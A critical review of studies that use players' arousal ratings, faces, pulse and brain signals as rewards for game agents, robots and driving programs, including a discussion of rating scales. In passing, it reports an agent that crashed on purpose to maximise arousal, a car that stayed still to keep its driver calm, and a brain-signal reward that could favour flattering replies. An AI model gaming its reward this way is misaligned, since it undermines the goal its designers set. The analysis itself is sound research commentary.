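- To save computing time, the lookup searched only a small subset of the sessions, which narrowed the range further.
- Rescaling each player's ratings, and then treating the differences between them as amounts, may have brought back personal differences in how people use the cursor.
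- The reward averaged over the whole session, and a shorter window might have separated the agents better.

A more varied game would help with the second explanation and perhaps the first, but the formula would still give generous scores to agents that stay near the middle.

### Three rewards for a rally driver

The next test used a more demanding game, Solid Rally, in which the player drives a rally car against three computer-controlled opponents on a track with bends, a bridge and a loop. Each lap has eight checkpoints worth a point each, so two laps give 16 points. *Play with Emotion* used an archive of up to 4,800 cells, which distinguished the car's speed, direction, place on the track, lap and closeness to a rival. Each run returned to the archive 500,000 times and tried 25 actions after each return.

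The target also changed, from the average trace of all players to the average trace of the 27 experts. The researchers identified these experts by sorting 108 sessions by how people drove. All 27 completed both laps within 88.25 seconds and scored the full 16 points.

The paper compares three arousal rewards. Each is based on a comparison of h, the arousal taken from the five closest human moments, with t, the experts' average arousal. Two use the squared similarity, S = (1 − |h − t|)².

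The regression reward is the average of S over the session. The uncertainty reward is the average of S / (1 + σ), where σ is the standard deviation of the five looked-up values, so a match counts for less when those five players disagreed. For example, a moment with S at 0.90 and σ at 0.2 scores 0.75. Because arousal lies between 0 and 1, σ can't exceed 0.5, so disagreement can reduce the reward by no more than a third.

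The confidence reward averages scores of +1 when |h − t| < c and −1 otherwise, where c is the margin of the 95% confidence interval around the experts' average. This is an odd standard, because a confidence interval for an average is much narrower than the spread of individual experts. If expert arousal were normally distributed, only about 29% of 27 experts would fall inside the band at any moment, and a typical expert would earn about −0.4.

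The team ran each agent three times for 90 seconds of driving. The arousal agreement below is a concordance correlation with the experts' average trace. It is 1 when two traces coincide and near 0 when they are unrelated.

| Agent | Score (of 16) | Arousal agreement | Confidence reward | Archive filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.54 | – |
| Maximise score | 12.33 ± 0.53 | 0.11 | −0.47 | 72% |
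| Maximise arousal | 3.00 ± 2.44 | 0.10 | −0.59 | 47% |
| Regression | 11.00 ± 2.44 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 82% |
| Uncertainty | 9.33 ± 2.13 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 75% |
| Confidence | 8.00 ± 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 60% |

The confidence agent earned a reward of 0.54, which means its arousal was inside the band about 77% of the time, compared with 23% for random play. But it also drove slowly and scored only 8. The researchers suspect that the all-or-nothing reward gave the search too little information. A near miss is penalised as much as a large one, so the reward doesn't show when the agent is getting closer.

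The regression agent is the most impressive. It scored 11 without being rewarded for passing checkpoints, and its arousal followed the experts' much more closely than random play did. But it still drove differently from the experts, spending 32% of its time off the road compared with their 11% or so, and averaging a speed of 33 compared with their 48.

Trained agents scored 0.75 for arousal and random play scored 0.12, a far wider gap than in Endless, but both the game and the measure are different. A flat trace near the average earns nothing under concordance but scores well under the similarity reward. *Generative Personas That Behave and Experience Like Humans* (2022), a companion study of the same game by Barthet, Liapis and two colleagues, scored random play with the similarity reward. Random play again scored high for every group of players, because their average traces stayed close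 to 0.5. So the Solid agents learned to follow the shape of expert arousal, but from a reward that still gave random play high scores.

### The driver that looked for trouble

Matching was the safer choice, because the agent that maximised arousal drove badly. It scored 3 of 16, never finished a lap, spent 60% of its time off the road and swerved even when it was on a good line. Barthet and colleagues think that players had marked their own mistakes as highly arousing, presumably from frustration, so the agent learned to make mistakes. Consistent with this, higher arousal ratings correlated with being off the road (0.38) and being in the air (0.39).

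The agent raised its average arousal to 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the regression agent. It had found states that players rated as intense even on straight stretches. The regression agent reached high arousal only in the loop, where the researchers thought a player would feel it too.

### Did emotion improve the agent's decisions?

*Play with Emotion* also tests a version of the somatic marker hypothesis, the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio's proposal that emotion helps people make decisions. It does this by changing how Go-Blend picks the next cell to explore from. In this experiment the agent is rewarded only for its game score, and arousal influences which cells it starts from.

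The standard method gives every cell in the archive the same chance of being chosen as the starting point. The first alternative makes that chance proportional to the cell's arousal reward, so a cell with a reward of 0.5 is 1.25 times as likely to be chosen as a cell with 0.4. The second alternative also divides the reward by √(C + 1), where C is the number of times the program has already started from that cell, to keep it from starting from the same few cells repeatedly.

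Choosing states with equal probability gave an average score of 12.33. The first alternative gave 13.33 and the second 12.67. All three figures have a margin of 0.53. The paper concludes that choosing states by arousal improved play, "validating Damasio's hypothesis in the domain of games".

The evidence for this is thin. The two main intervals, 11.80 to 12.86 and 12.80 to 13.86, overlap slightly. Scores are whole numbers of checkpoints, so the averages and margins suggest that the three runs in each group scored 12, 12 and 13 with equal chances, and 13, 13 and 14 with the arousal weighting. If so, the whole effect is three checkpoints across three runs. If those six scores were split at random into two groups of three, the second group would be at least this far ahead 3 times in 20. The printed margins are also too small for so few runs. The usual correction would widen them to about 1.4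 points either way.

The archive filled to 73% with arousal weighting and 72% without, a difference well within the margins of error, so this result doesn't settle the matter. The weighting was also not strong. If most cells have fairly high arousal rewards, as the results for random play suggest, they are almost equally likely to be selected even with the weighting.

Even a solid improvement would not show that emotion was responsible. The researchers found that arousal was easier to predict off the road and in the air. They suggest that the weighting made the program return to those parts of the track more often, which gave it more practice at the difficult turns. The driving figures support this explanation, since time off the road fell from 34% to 28% under the first alternative and 26% under the second. But extra practice at difficult places might help no matter which signal selected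 them. A fair test would compare arousal with another signal, such as closeness to a bend, and with arousal values shuffled between cells.

The first experiment gives a different reason to use emotion to guide exploration. The regression agent filled 82% of its archive, compared with 72% for the score-maximising agent, although with a margin of ten points. Its archive also contained a route that scored higher than the score-maximising agent did. One likely reason is that checkpoints are far apart. Between them, the score gives no feedback on how well the car is driving, whereas the arousal reward changes all the time. *Generative Personas* likewise argues that the sparse score leaves the search without direction between checkpoints. A reward for distance driven along the track would also fill those gaps, without using emotion.

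### What the expert trace may give away

Another reason to be careful about the regression agent's 11 points is that the experts' average arousal trace is tied to elapsed time. All the experts drove the same track at a similar pace, so they reached the loop, where arousal was high, at roughly the same time. To match a peak at, say, 20 seconds, the agent needs to be somewhere that experts found arousing at 20 seconds, and the easiest such place may be the loop itself. The trace could therefore partly reward the agent for keeping up with the experts.

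*Generative Personas* provides some evidence for this. It sorted the same 108 players into four groups and trained agents solely to match each group's arousal.

| Group matched | Players' first lap (seconds) | Score of arousal-only agent (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 70.5 | 4.33 ± 0.53 |
| Intermediate | 53.0 | 2.67 ± 4.27 |
| Advanced | 47.1 | 7.00 ± 6.06 |
| Expert | 42.0 | 11.00 ± 2.44 |

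Most beginners got round the track and averaged 14 points, so their arousal should have helped more than this if arousal were a good guide to driving in general. The paper's explanation is that experts finish sooner, so their shorter trace pushes the agent to find quicker routes. Agents that matched beginners explored none of the situations in the second lap, and those that matched intermediate players explored 40%. The expert result and its margin are the same as in *Play with Emotion* and may come from the same runs, so the result doesn't count as a replication.

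The timetable explanation has limits. The agent never saw the experts' positions, and it could benefit from the timing in their average trace only because players rated similar parts of the track in similar ways. The groups also differ in more than speed, since experts drove alike and their traces may simply be more consistent.

Some simple controls would separate these possibilities. Researchers could delay the expert trace by ten seconds and see whether the score falls sharply. They could also replace arousal with a measure that involves no feeling, such as the experts' speed at each moment. If an agent that matched only the experts' speed drove equally well, the arousal ratings would have added little beyond timing. Neither paper reports such a control.

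*Generative Personas* also reports that agents rewarded only for matching a group's score over time matched its arousal better than random play did. This suggests that feeling and driving are closely connected in this game. An agent that gets round the track at the group's pace meets the exciting parts when the group does. This is useful for testing games, but it makes it hard to tell what the arousal ratings contribute on their own.

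### After the first two studies

In the Malta group's later paper, *Closing the Affective Loop via Experience-Driven Reinforcement Learning Designers*, Go-Blend builds racetracks instead of driving on them. The researchers measured how often the simulated driver's predicted arousal moved in the same direction as the target. When the target rose steadily, the two moved together 72% of the time with a designer that laid track pieces at random and 88% with the trained designer. When the target fell steadily, the figures were 66% and 82%. Training added about 16 points in both cases, a larger improvement over chance than in Endless.

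The results vary a good deal between players. For one group of skilled but unexcited drivers, random tracks already agreed with the rising target 90% of the time, and training raised this to 97%. For a falling target, training raised the same group's figure from 36% to only 53%. The simulated driver is also a poor stand-in for either group of experts, because it accelerates constantly and runs into opponents that a person would avoid. All the annotations come from a single track layout, and the paper leaves testing whether people feel what the model predicts on the new tracks to future work.

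The group's other 2024 project, the Affectively Framework, provides three AGAIN games as shared test environments. Agents that pursued only rising arousal scored zero in all three. The framework's project page lists no later paper, and this direct line of work seems to have slowed since.

Pinitas et al. (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Affect Modelling via Variance Regularisation Pruning*, still use the recordings from Endless, Solid and a shooting game to model players' arousal on devices with limited computing power. Their models predict arousal, and there is no agent to reward. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists AGAIN as a resource but warns that it measures self-annotated arousal, not general quality. The survey *Artificial Emotion* says that defining affective rewards remains a central challenge for reinforcement learning. Lopes, Fachada and Fonseca (2025),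 in *Closing the Loop in Affect-Driven Game Adaptation*, point to the practical difficulty of deciding how a game should change once a player's state has been recognised.

Game testing was the original purpose, and *PlayCraft* (2026) offers another way to do it, using agents based on large general-purpose models such as GPT-6. These agents play from the images on the screen with the same controls as a person, learn from repeated attempts, and then describe the experience in words. A studio could use such an agent on a new game without first recording a hundred players, whereas Go-Blend needs those recordings. But the description comes from the model, so the studio would still need some real players to find out whether it matches what they felt.

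## Can faces, heartbeats and brain signals serve as reward?

The arousal-matching agents at Malta depended on people who rated recordings of their own play. Faces, pulses and brain signals could provide a reward without that work, but most studies of them need a decoder, a model trained on labelled examples to predict what the signal usually accompanies. The labels therefore largely determine what the reward means. A decoder trained on examples of robots making mistakes estimates whether a robot has made a mistake, whatever else the person wearing the sensor may have felt.

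### Faces

In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) paid seventeen participants based on the outcome of a simple game so that they would care about it. The participants watched a bus drive around a grid, gaining 6 points for picking up a passenger and losing 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. They knew that their pay depended on the bus's earnings and that the researchers were recording their reactions, but not what the recordings were for. In earlier studies, participants were told to teach with their faces, which may have led them to exaggerate.

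The researchers first tested whether people could rank the objects in a game from participants' faces, as they wanted a program to do. Each of the six authors watched the faces next to a version of the game that hid what the objects were, then ranked the three kinds of object from best to worst. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.21, and the best author's was 0.57. This means that the authors put about 60% of pairs in the right order on average, and the best author 78%, compared with 50% for guessing. Only the best author did significantly better than chance.

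A neural network then learned to predict, from a short stretch of head movements and facial muscle activity, which of the three rewards the bus had just received. On new episodes with the same people, it ranked the objects better than chance. In a live test with ten new people, the bus updated its estimate of which objects were worth collecting after each reaction, and it earned more than a random policy in nine of the ten sessions. In seven, the most probable ranking at the end was one that leads to the best behaviour. A random policy is easy to beat, but each session lasted only one episode, so the bus had very little time to learn.

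The network's only input is the face, so in principle it can work on tasks other than the game. Fourteen of the participants also watched a robot sort rubbish, in which recycling a can earned 2 points and recycling anything else lost 1. When Cui and colleagues averaged the network's scores over all viewers, its ranking of eight robot runs had a correlation of 0.70 with the true ranking. Averaging removes much of the noise in any one person's face, but a robot with a single owner could not average across viewers.

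The network learned how people look when the money they expect to receive goes up or down. That is a reasonable stand-in for value in a game with a payout. But people at home don't earn money based on how well a vacuum cleaner works, and they usually aren't watching it.

A program that draws pictures has no score to judge them by, so Jaques, McCleary and colleagues (2018), in *Learning via social awareness*, used people's facial expressions. Webcams recorded 28 people looking at 334 sketches by Sketch RNN, a neural network that draws things such as cats and crabs. Software estimated how amused, content, sad or concentrated each viewer looked, relative to that viewer's average expression. One network learned to predict these reactions from the compressed code that Sketch RNN uses for each drawing, and another learned to adjust the code to improve the predicted reaction. This isn't reinforcement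 learning, but it also treats the signal as something to increase.

The team used a pilot with seven people to decide which expressions to encourage. Contentment had a correlation of 0.58 with the pilot viewers' ratings of sketch quality, and concentration, which shows as a frown, had a correlation of −0.58. After training, 79 people compared old and new sketches. They preferred the new ones 2,843 times and the old ones 1,770 times, or about 62% to 38%. In a separate test with 76 people, the new sketches drew more amusement and less sadness. Changes in contentment and concentration were also in the intended direction, but were not significant.

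The stated preferences are the stronger evidence, because a program could make people smile more without drawing better. Jaques and colleagues noticed that users smiled at the idea of an AI making drawings and at their own faces on the screen, and one user beamed at a scribble. The trained program also seems to have learned that people smile more at cats with large, smiling faces, which may reflect how people respond to smiling cats more than the quality of the drawings. People also looked sadder the more sketches they had seen (a correlation of 0.25), so the same expression could mean different things at the start and end of a session.

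### Does a face show what someone feels?

Psychologists disagree about how much anyone can infer from a face. In a 2019 review, *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues accepted that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations, and even within one situation, and the same expression can accompany several emotions. The reviewers concluded that inferring happiness from a smile, or anger from a scowl, is not justified in the way much commercial technology assumes.

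Even when a facial expression is linked to an emotion, inferring the emotion from the expression can be wrong most of the time. Suppose someone is angry 5% of the time, and scowls in 30% of their angry moments and 5% of the others. They are six times as likely to scowl when angry, yet fewer than a quarter of their scowls occur when they are angry. The rest may come from bright sunlight or concentration.

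Other researchers think expressions are more regular than this suggests. In 2021 Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used software to identify 16 kinds of expression in six million videos from 144 countries. Each kind tended to appear in particular contexts, and about 70% of these associations held across the world's regions. The study used far more natural footage than earlier work, much of which relied on posed photographs. However, human raters had supplied the labels used to train its software, and the videos do not record what the people in them felt. The study therefore supports a regular link between expressions and contexts, but does not establish whether expressions are regularly linked to feelings.

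Some psychologists go further than Barrett and regard facial displays mainly as tools for influencing other people. Cui and colleagues cite this view, and note that a smile could mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration. Their method partly avoids the dispute because it never names an emotion. It only needs facial expressions to vary with gains and losses in the setting where it learned, which is consistent with Barrett's review. The learned mapping may therefore fail in other settings. Cui and colleagues also warn that it may work badly for groups of people who are scarce in the training data, and that someone who knows a robot adapts to their face could deliberately make expressions to manipulate the robot.

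These doubts have influenced the law. Since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, and the ban doesn't cover a game or a household robot used at home. Jaques and colleagues imagined a home assistant that would learn from its user's angry or frustrated tone. An EU employer who installed the same assistant in an office would probably break the law. It is less clear how the ban applies to a system such as EMPATHIC, which estimates reward directly from facial movements.

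### A nervous driver's pulse

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) attached an optical pulse sensor to the index fingers of four people, who each drove a car through a simulated maze for about 20 minutes. The sensor measures how much the volume of blood in the finger changes with each heartbeat. When someone is startled or anxious, the body diverts blood from the extremities to the organs and working muscles, and the pulses shrink. In one recording, the pulses began to shrink before the driver hit a wall.

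The researchers rescaled each recording so that pulse size ran from 0 to 1, and trained a neural network to predict pulse size from the driver's view of the road. The typical error was between 0.10 and 0.19 on the last quarter of each drive, which they had held back for testing. The error from random guesses was 0.21 larger on average, but this is a weak comparison because always guessing a driver's average pulse size would also beat random guesses.

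The network then supplied part of the reward for a self-driving car in the same maze:

reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse size

Here λ is the weight on the task, whereas in Go-Blend it was the weight on arousal. A large pulse means a calm driver, so the formula rewards calm. McDuff and Kapoor tried three tasks (driving fast, getting far from the start, and reaching a goal). A crash ended the run and carried a penalty of 10. In all three tasks, a suitable mixture made the car learn faster than either reward alone, and a λ of around 0.25 often worked best. When nearly all the weight was on the predicted pulse, the car hardly moved, because a stationary car doesn't alarm the driver.

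The Malta agent that maximised arousal had the opposite fault: it sought out trouble. Measuring arousal more accurately would not fix either fault. McDuff and Kapoor rewarded calm because they wanted a safe car, but the designer of a racing game might want to reward arousal. The designer has to choose, because a pulse contains no information about which is better.

In one variant, the pulse made up the whole reward in the first episode, half in the second and about 1% by the hundredth. The car learned quickly not to crash and kept going longer than with a fixed mixture. This is an attractive way to use a crude signal, because the pulse has most influence when the car has learned least about driving, and the task reward governs nearly all later training.

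McDuff and Kapoor also ran a control that the Malta experiments lacked. To check whether the network was only estimating how close the car was to a wall, they replaced the predicted pulse with a reward that rose with distance from the wall. The car learned less well with this reward, which they attribute to the pulse network picking up more of the context, such as fast turns in tight spaces. They tested only one formula on one task, so a better hand-written reward might have matched the predicted pulse. The main results also rely on the model of one driver, who had found the task very stressful and whose pulse was the hardest of the four to predict, although the other drivers' models gave similar results.

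In 2019 Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor applied a related idea to smiles. According to Cui and colleagues, the three modelled how likely human demonstrators were to smile during a task, then biased an agent towards behaviour that raised this likelihood. This improved the agent's exploration.

### Noticing a robot's mistake

Brain signals might provide more specific information than arousal. When a person notices an error, EEG can detect a response called an error-related potential, which occurs without any intention to communicate. A single response is hard to distinguish from other brain activity, so a decoder estimates the probability that one occurred.

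Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm using a reward that included one minus the decoder's estimated probability of an error response. An estimated probability of 0.8 therefore contributes 0.2. The arm had to pick up a can and carry it to a goal without hitting the objects around it. Towards the end of training, it succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm rewarded only for success and penalised for collisions never succeeded, and one with a detailed hand-written reward for following a good path succeeded in 54%.

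Kim and colleagues trained their decoders on a public dataset of twelve people who had watched a robot make mistakes. For each person, they used a decoder trained on the other eleven. Accuracy was typically 70% to 90%, but barely above chance for a few people. The team reports that the arm still learned with some of the weaker decoders.

In a second experiment in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, Kim, Shin and Jang (2025) varied the weight of the brain signal. They added 0.5 minus the error probability to the reward, so an uncertain reading left the reward unchanged and a likely error lowered it.

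| Weight on brain signal | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 2.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 2.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.74 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 | 2.41 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 | 3.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.86 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a moderate weight speeds up learning and that too much makes the robot overcautious. The low success rate and few collisions at a weight of 0.5 fit this explanation, as does the motionless car in the maze. But the results vary widely between attempts, with standard deviations of at least 0.3 for success and 9 for collisions, so the differences in collisions are weak evidence of caution. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, the arm learned best at 0.7, the highest weight tried. The two experiments differ in reward formula and length of training, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

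A larger problem with both experiments is that nobody watched the simulated arms. The program replayed brain recordings of the twelve people watching a different robot, and neither paper explains how it matched a recording to what the arm had just done. If it chose recordings of noticed errors whenever the arm went wrong, it already had a rule for identifying wrong actions, and the brain signal was a noisy copy of that rule's output. If it did not, the signal had little to do with the arm's actions. Repeating the training with the recordings shuffled would show how much of the improvement came from their content.

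Even with a live observer, an error response would reflect what that person expected. Someone who thinks a robot is reaching for the cup may register an error when it takes the plate, even if they don't mind which it brings. The response is useful evidence of mistakes as the observer understands the task, but the observer can also dislike an action they fully expected.

### Decoders and new people

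A decoder that works only for the people it learned from has limited use as a reward. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, tested whether a decoder could work for other people, using functional near-infrared spectroscopy to measure blood flow at the front of the brain. They recruited 25 people and excluded two from the analysis. Participants either watched or controlled a robot arm, a lunar lander and the game Flappy Bird for two to five minutes at a time. The decoder used the blood-flow signals to classify the agent's performance as good or bad or, in a harder version, as optimal, suboptimal or as bad as possible.

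The team measured success by the F1 score, which is high only if most of the cases a decoder flags are correct and it also finds most of the cases there are. The average was 0.67 for two classes and 0.46 for three. The ranges across the six combinations of task and role show what happened with people the decoder had not seen before:

| | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |
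| People in the training data | 0.61–0.72 | 0.35–0.51 |
| New people | 0.44–0.54 | 0.26–0.33 |
| New people after calibration | 0.52–0.57 | 0.35–0.51 |

In most conditions, the decoder did no better than guessing on new people. Calibrating it by training it further on about a fifth of the new person's data reportedly raised scores by 17% for two classes and 41% for three, but these are relative gains on scores near or below chance. The best two-class score after calibration was only 0.57.

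The scores for familiar people may also be somewhat too high. Each example covered five to seven seconds of signal, and a new one began every one or two seconds, so neighbouring examples overlapped. If some fell in the training data and others in the test data, the decoder was tested partly on signal it had been trained on. Boredom may have made decoding harder, since participants described watching the lander and Flappy Bird as boring.

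The 2025 study did not train an agent. In the follow-up, Santaniello and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm, mixing recordings from 21 people into its early experience, and compared several ways of using the decoder's output. Adding it to the reward made little or no difference. Using it to decide how often the robot should study each past experience gave a modest improvement. Adding it to the robot's Q-values, which are its estimates of how much total reward will follow from each action, worked best. The team thinks this is because changing Q-values influences the policy most directly.

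So the brain signal helped the robot learn, but hardly at all when used as a reward. When the researchers corrupted the decoder's output with random errors, the gain from changing Q-values shrank, which suggests that the output contained useful information. But the program combined this output with the typical Q-value for good or bad actions, which came from the task rather than the brain signal. The decoder's labels also came from policies that already performed the task almost perfectly. A robot with access to such a policy hardly needs a human observer, so the useful test would be a task that nobody has solved, preferably with a person whose data wasn't used to train the decoder. The robot experiment doesn't test this, and the 2025 scores for new people are discouraging.

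### Surprise on the road

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) recorded drivers' brain activity and, as in the maze experiment, predicted the human response from what the driver sees. They recruited 32 people to drive in virtual reality and kept data from 20, excluding the rest for motion sickness or lack of engagement. Participants followed a car that braked suddenly at unpredictable moments. The researchers measured the P3, a peak in brain activity about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a surprising event, and sorted the events by whether the response was strong or weak.

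A small neural network learned to predict from simplified images of the road whether the response would be strong. Its average accuracy was 82%, compared with 50% for guessing. The self-driving program then lost up to one point at every moment, depending on the network's estimated probability of a strong response. It also lost 100 points for a collision and one point for nearly stopping, to discourage it from avoiding collisions by not moving.

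The team tested the program in simulated towns where it had not trained. The driving score, out of 100, combines the distance completed with a penalty for collisions. The margins come from five training runs.

| Training method | Emergency braking | Left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 16 ± 19 | 45 ± 19 |
| Reward learned from people's comparisons of clips | 66 ± 39 | 49 ± 28 |
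| Reward with predicted brain response | 79 ± 31 | 57 ± 10 |

In the braking test, the improvement over standard training is probably too large to be due to chance. The 13-point lead over ordinary human feedback means little, because the runs vary by more than 30 points. For the human feedback, three people made 2,000 choices between pairs of clips, which took about ten hours. Recording brain activity from 32 volunteers is hardly less work, although the driving program needs no sensors afterwards.

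Zhuang and colleagues treat the P3 as a sign of mental effort or difficulty. In support of this, it was larger when participants had to brake than when an AI system braked for them. But surprise alone can produce a P3-like response, even when the surprising event doesn't matter. In their braking scenario, the surprising event was nearly always a danger, so penalising it made sense. In a film recommender, the same penalty would count against plot twists that viewers enjoy. Zhuang and colleagues also describe their predictor as specific to the scenarios it was trained on.

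### Asking whether someone is satisfied

None of these decoders learned from people's own opinion of the result. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer. Ten healthy volunteers each looked at 130 AI-generated images alongside their prompts and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. The best decoder predicted their answers from EEG with 81% accuracy. The researchers designed the system for people who cannot easily speak or move. If it detects dissatisfaction, a language model rewrites the prompt and the image generator tries again. The signal doesn't train either model, so the system learns nothing from one image to the next.

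With 81% accuracy, the system would often try again unnecessarily. Suppose a user likes 90 images out of 100, and the decoder is equally accurate for liked and disliked ones. It would flag about 17 images that the user likes and 8 that they don't, so about two-thirds of the new attempts would replace a picture the user liked. The accuracy may also be lower in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues asked for every judgement twice and removed the trials in which people changed their minds, which is when preferences are least clear. Their decoder also learned from the two seconds just before the button press, so people who cannot press a button would need another way to mark when they had decided.

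*A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, the theoretical proposal to train large models on brain data, cites this experiment as possible early evidence for its approach. The experiment shows that EEG can reveal satisfaction to some degree. It doesn't show that a model trained on such signals would improve, because no model was learning. The proposal, which its author Maël Donoso calls reinforcement learning from human brain, would add a term to the score that a language model learns to increase:

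score = r + αB − β log(π / π_ref)

In this formula, r is the rating that a reward model predicts for a reply, and B is a measured or predicted signal from brain regions involved in valuation. π and π_ref are the probabilities that the new and the original model give to the reply, so the last term discourages the new model from drifting too far from its original behaviour. The weights α and β set how much the second and third terms count.

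The choice of α matters most when brain signals and ratings favour different replies. Suppose one reply has a predicted rating of 0.7 and a brain signal of 0.2, and another has 0.6 and 0.5. Leaving out the formula's last term, the first reply scores higher (0.74 to 0.70) if α is 0.2, but the second scores higher (0.85 to 0.80) if α is 0.5. An annotator might rate the first reply higher because it is accurate, but respond more strongly to the second because it is flattering. The formula counts both as evidence of what the person values, but includes no way to decide which to trust.

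Donoso also suggests less ambitious uses. Signs of confidence could determine how much each rating counts, and signs of surprise could pick out replies that deserve a closer look. Both uses leave the final judgement to the annotator. He acknowledges that activity in a brain region does not straightforwardly identify a mental process, and that brain data differ greatly between people. Before the formula could add B to a rating, someone would have to put both on a common scale for every annotator. Donoso assumes suitable normalisation but doesn't specify how to do it.

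## Do emotion ratings measure amounts or only order, and do raters agree?

Donoso proposes adding a brain signal to a rating, which makes sense only if both numbers measure amounts. Emotion ratings may not. Suppose a woman plays a horror game and then describes three rooms. If she says that the hall made her curious, the corridor sad and the cellar afraid, her answers are nominal data, which name feelings without ordering them. If she says that the corridor frightened her more than the hall, and the cellar more than the corridor, her answers are ordinal data. If she rates her fear in the three rooms at 2, 4 and 8, and means that the second increase was twice as large as the first, her ratings are interval data. Even then, we could not conclude that the cellar was four times as frightening as the hall, because an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius, has no true zero.

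Whether ratings measure amounts or only order matters because a learning agent adds its rewards together. For example, a player might rate a game's hall as the least frightening room, the corridor as more frightening and the cellar as the most. An agent rewarded for the player's fear can lead the player either through the hall and the cellar or twice through the corridor. If only the order of the ratings means anything, the player's report fits scores of 1, 2 and 3 equally as well as 1, 2 and 10 or 1, 2 and 2.5. The first set makes the two routes equal, the second favours the cellar route by 11 to 4, and the third favours the corridor by 4 to 3.5.

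### The case for order

In *The Ordinal Nature of Emotions*, Yannakakis, Cowie and Busso argue that emotions are ordinal by nature. In their view, people can reliably say that one moment was more intense than another but struggle to put a number on either, possibly because of how the mind represents emotion. Yannakakis is also one of the researchers behind the Malta experiments.

Parthasarathy, Cowie and Busso (2016) recall in *Using Agreement on Direction of Change to Build Rank-Based Emotion Classifiers* that most early psychologists thought people could rank their sensations but not measure them. The psychologist S. S. Stevens later argued that people can assign numbers to sensations directly, but his results varied greatly with context. For the same two stimuli, people judged the brighter to be 100 times as bright as the darker in one setting and only about three times as bright in another.

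Adaptation level theory, which the psychologist Harry Helson developed from the 1940s, offers an explanation. In this theory, people experience things as departures from a default level, a weighted average of what they have encountered before. Suppose a jump scare has a strength of 0.5. It jolts a player whose recent moments averaged 0.3, but may relieve one who has just escaped a chase averaging 0.7. Yannakakis and colleagues conclude that equal ratings at different points in a session may not mean the same thing. This complicates state matching, which may take a rating from a player's first minute and use it for an agent in its last minute.

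In a related theory of decision-making, people judge an option by comparing it with examples from memory, and its value is its rank among them. A scare that is stronger than eight out of ten remembered scares would have a value of 0.8, whatever its absolute strength. Someone with milder memories would rate the same scare higher. Yannakakis and colleagues don't claim that the evidence shows this theory must be right.

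Much of their evidence shows that judgements are relative, which is a weaker claim than that they are ordinal. A relative judgement can still include an amount, as when today is six degrees warmer than yesterday. Helson's departures from a default level could also have sizes, and so could the responses of the brain cells they cite, which respond more strongly to an option as its value rises and more weakly as the alternatives improve. Only the theory of ranks in memory leaves out amounts entirely.

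### How well raters agree

The more direct evidence comes from people who rated the same recordings. In FeelTrace, a widely used tool, raters move a pointer within fixed limits while a video plays. Yannakakis and colleagues report how well FeelTrace raters agreed on conversations from SEMAINE, a collection in which people talk to a partner playing an angry, happy, gloomy or sensible character. They report agreement as Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistent a group of raters is. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually ask for at least 0.7.

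| What people rated | Average level | Size of rises | Size of falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Valence | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Arousal | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Power | 0.68 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Expectation | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

Raters agreed closely on which conversations were pleasant overall, but not on how much the pleasantness rose or fell within them. Alpha understates this difference because it grows with the number of raters. With six raters, the alpha of 0.92 for overall pleasantness corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.66 between any two raters, and the alpha of 0.49 for changes in pleasantness to only about 0.14. A reward computed every few seconds depends on these changes. For intensity, by contrast, raters agreed about as well on changes as on the level.

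Raters who disagree about the size of a change may or may not agree on its direction. To test this, Cowie and a colleague, Gary McKeown, devised a method that Parthasarathy and colleagues later used to train software. It divides each rater's trace into short stretches, three seconds long in most of the later tests, and averages each stretch. It then marks every pair of stretches as rising, falling or about equal, and keeps only the pairs on which a set proportion of raters agree. For intensity, valence and arousal, these directions passed a strict test of agreement much more often than the raw traces did. For expectation, meaning how predictable events seem, the raw traces did better. The comparison isn't quite even, because the two tests were of different kinds. The directions had to agree more than chance would explain, at a significance level of 0.01, while the raw traces needed an alpha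 above 0.85.

Yannakakis and Martínez, in *Grounding Truth via Ordinal Annotation*, instead asked raters for the direction of change from the start. Their tool, AffectRank, has eight buttons for changes in arousal, valence or both, which raters press only when they notice a change. Four trained annotators used both AffectRank and FeelTrace on five short videos. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to that expected by chance. Agreement on valence reached 0.41 with AffectRank but stayed below 0.3 with FeelTrace's averaged ratings. Yet Cronbach's alpha for the same FeelTrace valence ratings was as high as 0.9.

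Both figures can be right, because a constant gap between raters lowers Krippendorff's alpha but not Cronbach's. Suppose two people's ratings rise and fall together perfectly, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, but one person's are always 0.4 higher. Cronbach's alpha is then 1, and Krippendorff's is about 0. Some of the poor agreement with FeelTrace may therefore come from people using different parts of the scale, which a researcher can correct, rather than from different views of what happened in the video.

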